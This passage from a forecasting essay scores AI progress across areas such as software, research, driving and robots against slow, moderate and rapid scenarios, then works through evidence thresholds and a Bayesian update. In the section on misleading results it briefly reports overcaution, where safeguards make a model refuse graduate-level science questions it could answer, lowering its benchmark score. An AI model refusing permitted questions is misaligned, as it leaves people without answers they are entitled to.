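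| Factory robots | Met | Unknown | Not met | Long industrial use | Probably | Yes |

Software is still rated "partly met" because AI often fails at programming jobs on the Remote Labor Index, according to Welingelichte Kringen. The rapid clause for office work is not yet met, since none of the six models Hong describes met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Driving and factory work are marked "met" in the slow column mainly because those clauses require so little.

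For prize-winning novels and albums, "not met" is inferred from a lack of credible reports. A book that a Pulitzer jury would choose is likely to attract attention, so the lack of reports is evidence that none exists. A merely publishable novel could go unnoticed, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence about the moderate clause. Cost is hardly an obstacle for writing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of 40 dollars per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so it would cost about 100 dollars even if the model wrote twenty times that much while planning and revising.

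The most debatable entry is "partly met" for research in the moderate column. AI's mathematical results go well beyond the slow description, but the moderate clause is about laboratories that improve things like solar cells. Anthropic claims some progress in that direction. It says that before release, the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes the system card, in which the company reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise where teams of specialists did research with the model's help. The model often overestimated how new an idea was. Together, these results fit a very good assistant better than an autonomous laboratory.

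Management has a similar gap between preparing work and carrying it through. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a request to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas, chose a news service for equipment sales staff, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This preparation is impressive, but the moderate clause also covers the work that follows, such as dealing with late suppliers and cash shortages.

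### Three ways to combine uneven progress

Progress can be classified by scoring each area in the table. An area gets one point for every clause AI has met and half a point for every clause it has partly met. The total runs from 0, which falls short of the slow description, to 3, which matches the rapid one. Counting the unknown clauses first as not met and then as met gives a range for the total.

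Three rules for combining the areas seem natural: weighting all areas equally, counting only the six areas of cognitive work, or using only the weakest area. The last column applies these rules to an imagined December 2030 in which AI meets the rapid clauses on software, office work, research and management, and the moderate clauses on writing and music, while cars and robots match only the slow description.

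| Rule | Late 2026 | Imagined December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each area | 0.5 to 1.4: slow | 2.1: moderate |
| Cognitive work only | 0.4 to 1.4: slow | 2.7: rapid |
| Weakest area decides | 0 to 0.5: slow, or short of it | 1: slow |

For late 2026, the three rules differ only on whether AI has fully reached the slow description. All of them lead to a vote for slow because the question has no lower option. The margin is smallest for cognitive work. If every unknown clause for it were met, another half point in any one area would put the average midway between slow and moderate.

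In the imagined 2030, each rule gives a different scenario, even though everyone agrees on what AI can do. The result also depends on how the areas are grouped. Cars and robots make up three of the nine areas but only one of the five indicators that Karger and colleagues use. With those five, the equal-weight score rises from 2.1 to 2.4, almost enough to count as rapid.

The institute doesn't prescribe a rule for combining the areas. Classifying by the weakest area is hard to reconcile with choosing the best overall fit, because one lagging skill would outweigh everything else. Ignoring robots is also hard to justify, because each scenario description has a paragraph on cars and robots. Something close to an average across areas is the most faithful reading.

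Panelists may still give more weight to cognitive work, because many people think about AI that way. One Useful Thing, for example, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. A panelist used to that definition could ignore dishwashers without consciously deciding to.

### What to look for, and when

The next table lists results that would favour each scenario. The thresholds are suggestions, and each date is the earliest at which the result could reasonably be expected.

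| Area | Favours slow | Favours moderate | Favours rapid | Who could publish it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI still fails about half of 5-day jobs | Clients accept at least 90% of 5-day jobs | Clients prefer AI's work to that of the best freelancers | Center for AI Safety, Scale Labs | End of 2027; end of 2028 for rapid |
| Customer service | People still handle most difficult complaints | Firms operate for a year with almost no human agents and no rise in repeat complaints | AI beats the best human teams in blind comparisons | Firms, with outside auditors | End of 2028 |
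| Research | Specialists reject most unsupervised projects | Other groups replicate improvements from autonomous laboratories | Specialists accept most unsupervised projects, including experiments that would have taken people years | METR, journals, replicating laboratories | End of 2028 |
| Creative work | Novels still need heavy rewriting | Mainstream publishers release AI-drafted novels after normal editing | Judges who don't know the author rank an AI novel with prize winners | Publishers, researchers who run blind tests | Songs by the end of 2027, novels by the end of 2028, prize standard by December 2030 |
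| Management | Agents need help within a day | Agents finish projects of several days with real suppliers and budgets | Agents run a company for a year as well as a very capable chief executive | Epoch AI, METR, firms | Projects by the end of 2028, companies by December 2030 |
| Driving | Services still need long preparation for each city | One service goes wherever a person can drive | That service has almost no crashes over billions of miles and also drives off-road | Robotaxi companies, regulators | End of 2028; December 2030 for rapid |
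| Robots | Home robots still need remote staff | Robots wash up without help in unfamiliar American homes | Robots also repair plumbing, in homes abroad too | Independent testers, makers' records of remote help | End of 2028; December 2030 for rapid |

The table leaves out an 80% time horizon of 40 hours because almost any plausible growth rate would reach it by 2030. Suppose the probability of reaching it is 85% in the slow scenario, 97% in the moderate and 99% in the rapid. Reaching it would then favour rapid over slow by only 1.2 to 1, while missing it would favour slow over rapid by 15 to 1.

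Success in software alone would also not settle which scenario is unfolding. In the slowest of its three trajectories, the Government Office for Science expects AI to write nearly all code by 2030 and outperform experts in software engineering, but still lack original insight, skill at open-ended tasks and the ability to retain what it learns on the job. This trajectory assumes much greater software ability than the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario does, but it supports the idea that programming could advance quickly while other areas stay close to the slow scenario.

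The Remote Labor Index will probably stop separating moderate from rapid progress soon. The odds of success grew about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, and another year like that would bring the best automation rate to about 95%, which fits both scenarios. Scale Labs has evaluators score each result as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard set by a professional's work, and the automation rate combines the last two. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer does better than AI, so the share of results that exceed the professional's work would be better evidence for it than the combined rate. However, that share still compares AI with only one freelancer per project, who may not be among the best.

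#### Research without supervision

Unsupervised research separates the scenarios better because it requires judgement about which questions matter and which results to trust. The tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 already require this judgement, so repeating them would show whether AI systems' weakness in it is disappearing.

A stronger test would resemble the trial by Kirgis and colleagues but use at least 20 unpublished projects. Specialists would not know which papers came from AI, and the organisers would report every attempt. Twenty projects are enough to distinguish very different levels of ability. If specialists accept 60% of AI's projects in the long run, there is an 87% chance that at least half of the 20 will pass. If they accept only 20%, the chance is 0.3%. Some projects should require physical experiments, because otherwise the test would mostly repeat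 what proofs have shown.

#### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Forecasters predict a mixed outcome mainly because they expect robots to lag, so robots succeeding in homes would remove the main reason for that prediction. Anthropic's latest claims make this success a little more likely. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the company showed robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. The model also outperformed most systems built for robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot.

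If a general model can control robots without special training, some progress in digital work could carry over to physical work. But Anthropic chose the demonstrations, and a simulation can leave out wet plates, children and a misaligned dishwasher door. A convincing test would put robots into homes new to both them and their makers, without help from remote staff. If they did the dishes in 100 such homes without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3%.

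#### Weak signals from the labour market

Data on freelancers are relevant to the software clauses but hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers report more work than a year earlier and 15% report less. Clients had asked 36.6% of the digital freelancers to fix or finish something AI had produced.

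As AI improves, the number of such repair jobs could rise because more clients try AI, or fall because the results no longer need repair. A fall would support the moderate scenario's software clause only if clients were also giving AI more work.

Total employment is an even weaker indicator. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is a change of +1% by 2027 and −0.5% by 2030. An ordinary recession could easily hide an effect of that size.

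#### Why 2027 may be too early

Some of the best evidence will arrive late in the decade. In the Government Office for Science's slower trajectory, progress slows only after 2028, and in its fastest trajectory, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks only from 2029. Good results at the end of 2027 would therefore fit every trajectory, while a failure to improve by then would count more clearly against rapid progress.

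Official data can also arrive too late. Murphy and colleagues plan to settle LEAP's robotaxi question with data up to 1 January 2028 and again with data up to 1 January 2031. The second set will come after the panel has voted.

### A worked update, and how to count evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster starts with 30% for slow, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. The 30% is roughly what the economists' answers imply after a modest adjustment for the results of 2026. The split between moderate and rapid is invented.

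She is waiting for two results by the end of 2028. In the first, specialists accept at least 10 of 20 research projects that AI carried out without supervision. In the second, AI agents complete nine in ten operational projects of several days, with real suppliers and budgets. These likelihoods are illustrative:

| Probability of the result | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | 5% | 25% | 75% |
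| Management result, considered alone | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Management result, once the research result has happened | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The last row is much higher because both results require AI to maintain its judgement throughout a long, open-ended task. A single new model could produce both within weeks. Once the first has happened, the second would not be very surprising, even if progress is on the slow trajectory.

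If she ignores this connection, she uses the second row for the management result. If she allows for it, she uses the third:

| Her probabilities | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After the research result | 5% | 43% | 52% |
| After both, treated as independent | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| After both, treated as correlated | 4% | 41% | 55% |
| After neither, treated as independent | 52% | 46% | 2% |
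| After neither, treated as correlated | 47% | 49% | 4% |

The research result alone favours rapid over slow by 15 to 1. If the management result were independent, it would multiply that ratio by 8, to 120 to 1. Because the two results are correlated, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, to 22.5 to 1. Double counting therefore makes the evidence look more than five times as strong as it is, and raises the probability of rapid from 55% to 70%.

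If neither result appears by the deadline, treating the two failures as independent also overstates the evidence for slow progress. It makes slow the most probable scenario, whereas allowing for the correlation between them leaves moderate slightly ahead.

A robot result that was as likely as the management result in each scenario would probably add more evidence after the research result, because hands, sensors and manufacturing have less to do with research judgement than management does. That advantage would shrink if one general model ran both the research and the robots. The weight of any second result depends on how surprising it would still be, in each scenario, after the first.

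### Results that would mislead

The simplest misleading observation is a record score on a saturated benchmark, which would probably occur in every scenario. Low scores can also mislead, because safeguards sometimes make a model refuse questions it could answer, and this can look like a lack of knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

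AI revenue could jump without any new capability. The median firm in Ramp's data spends about 16 dollars a month on AI per employee. If such firms started spending 160 dollars on the models of 2026, AI companies would earn far more even if the models did not improve. Revenue would be better evidence of progress if it came from contracts under which customers pay only for finished work they accept.

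A pause in releases could look like a stall in AI progress, because the best public ECI score would stop rising in both cases. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know how capable laboratories' unreleased models are.

Estimates of the pace already depend on whether they include unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone can support the view that the rate of progress hardly changed apart from one step at Mythos. When METR included newer, unreleased models, the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

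Capabilities that a laboratory keeps internal also make the vote harder to predict. In 2030, a cautious panelist could reasonably ignore a system known only from a heavily redacted report, like METR's on Anthropic. A forecaster who correctly predicts such a system should therefore raise her probability of rapid capabilities more than her probability that the panel will vote for rapid.
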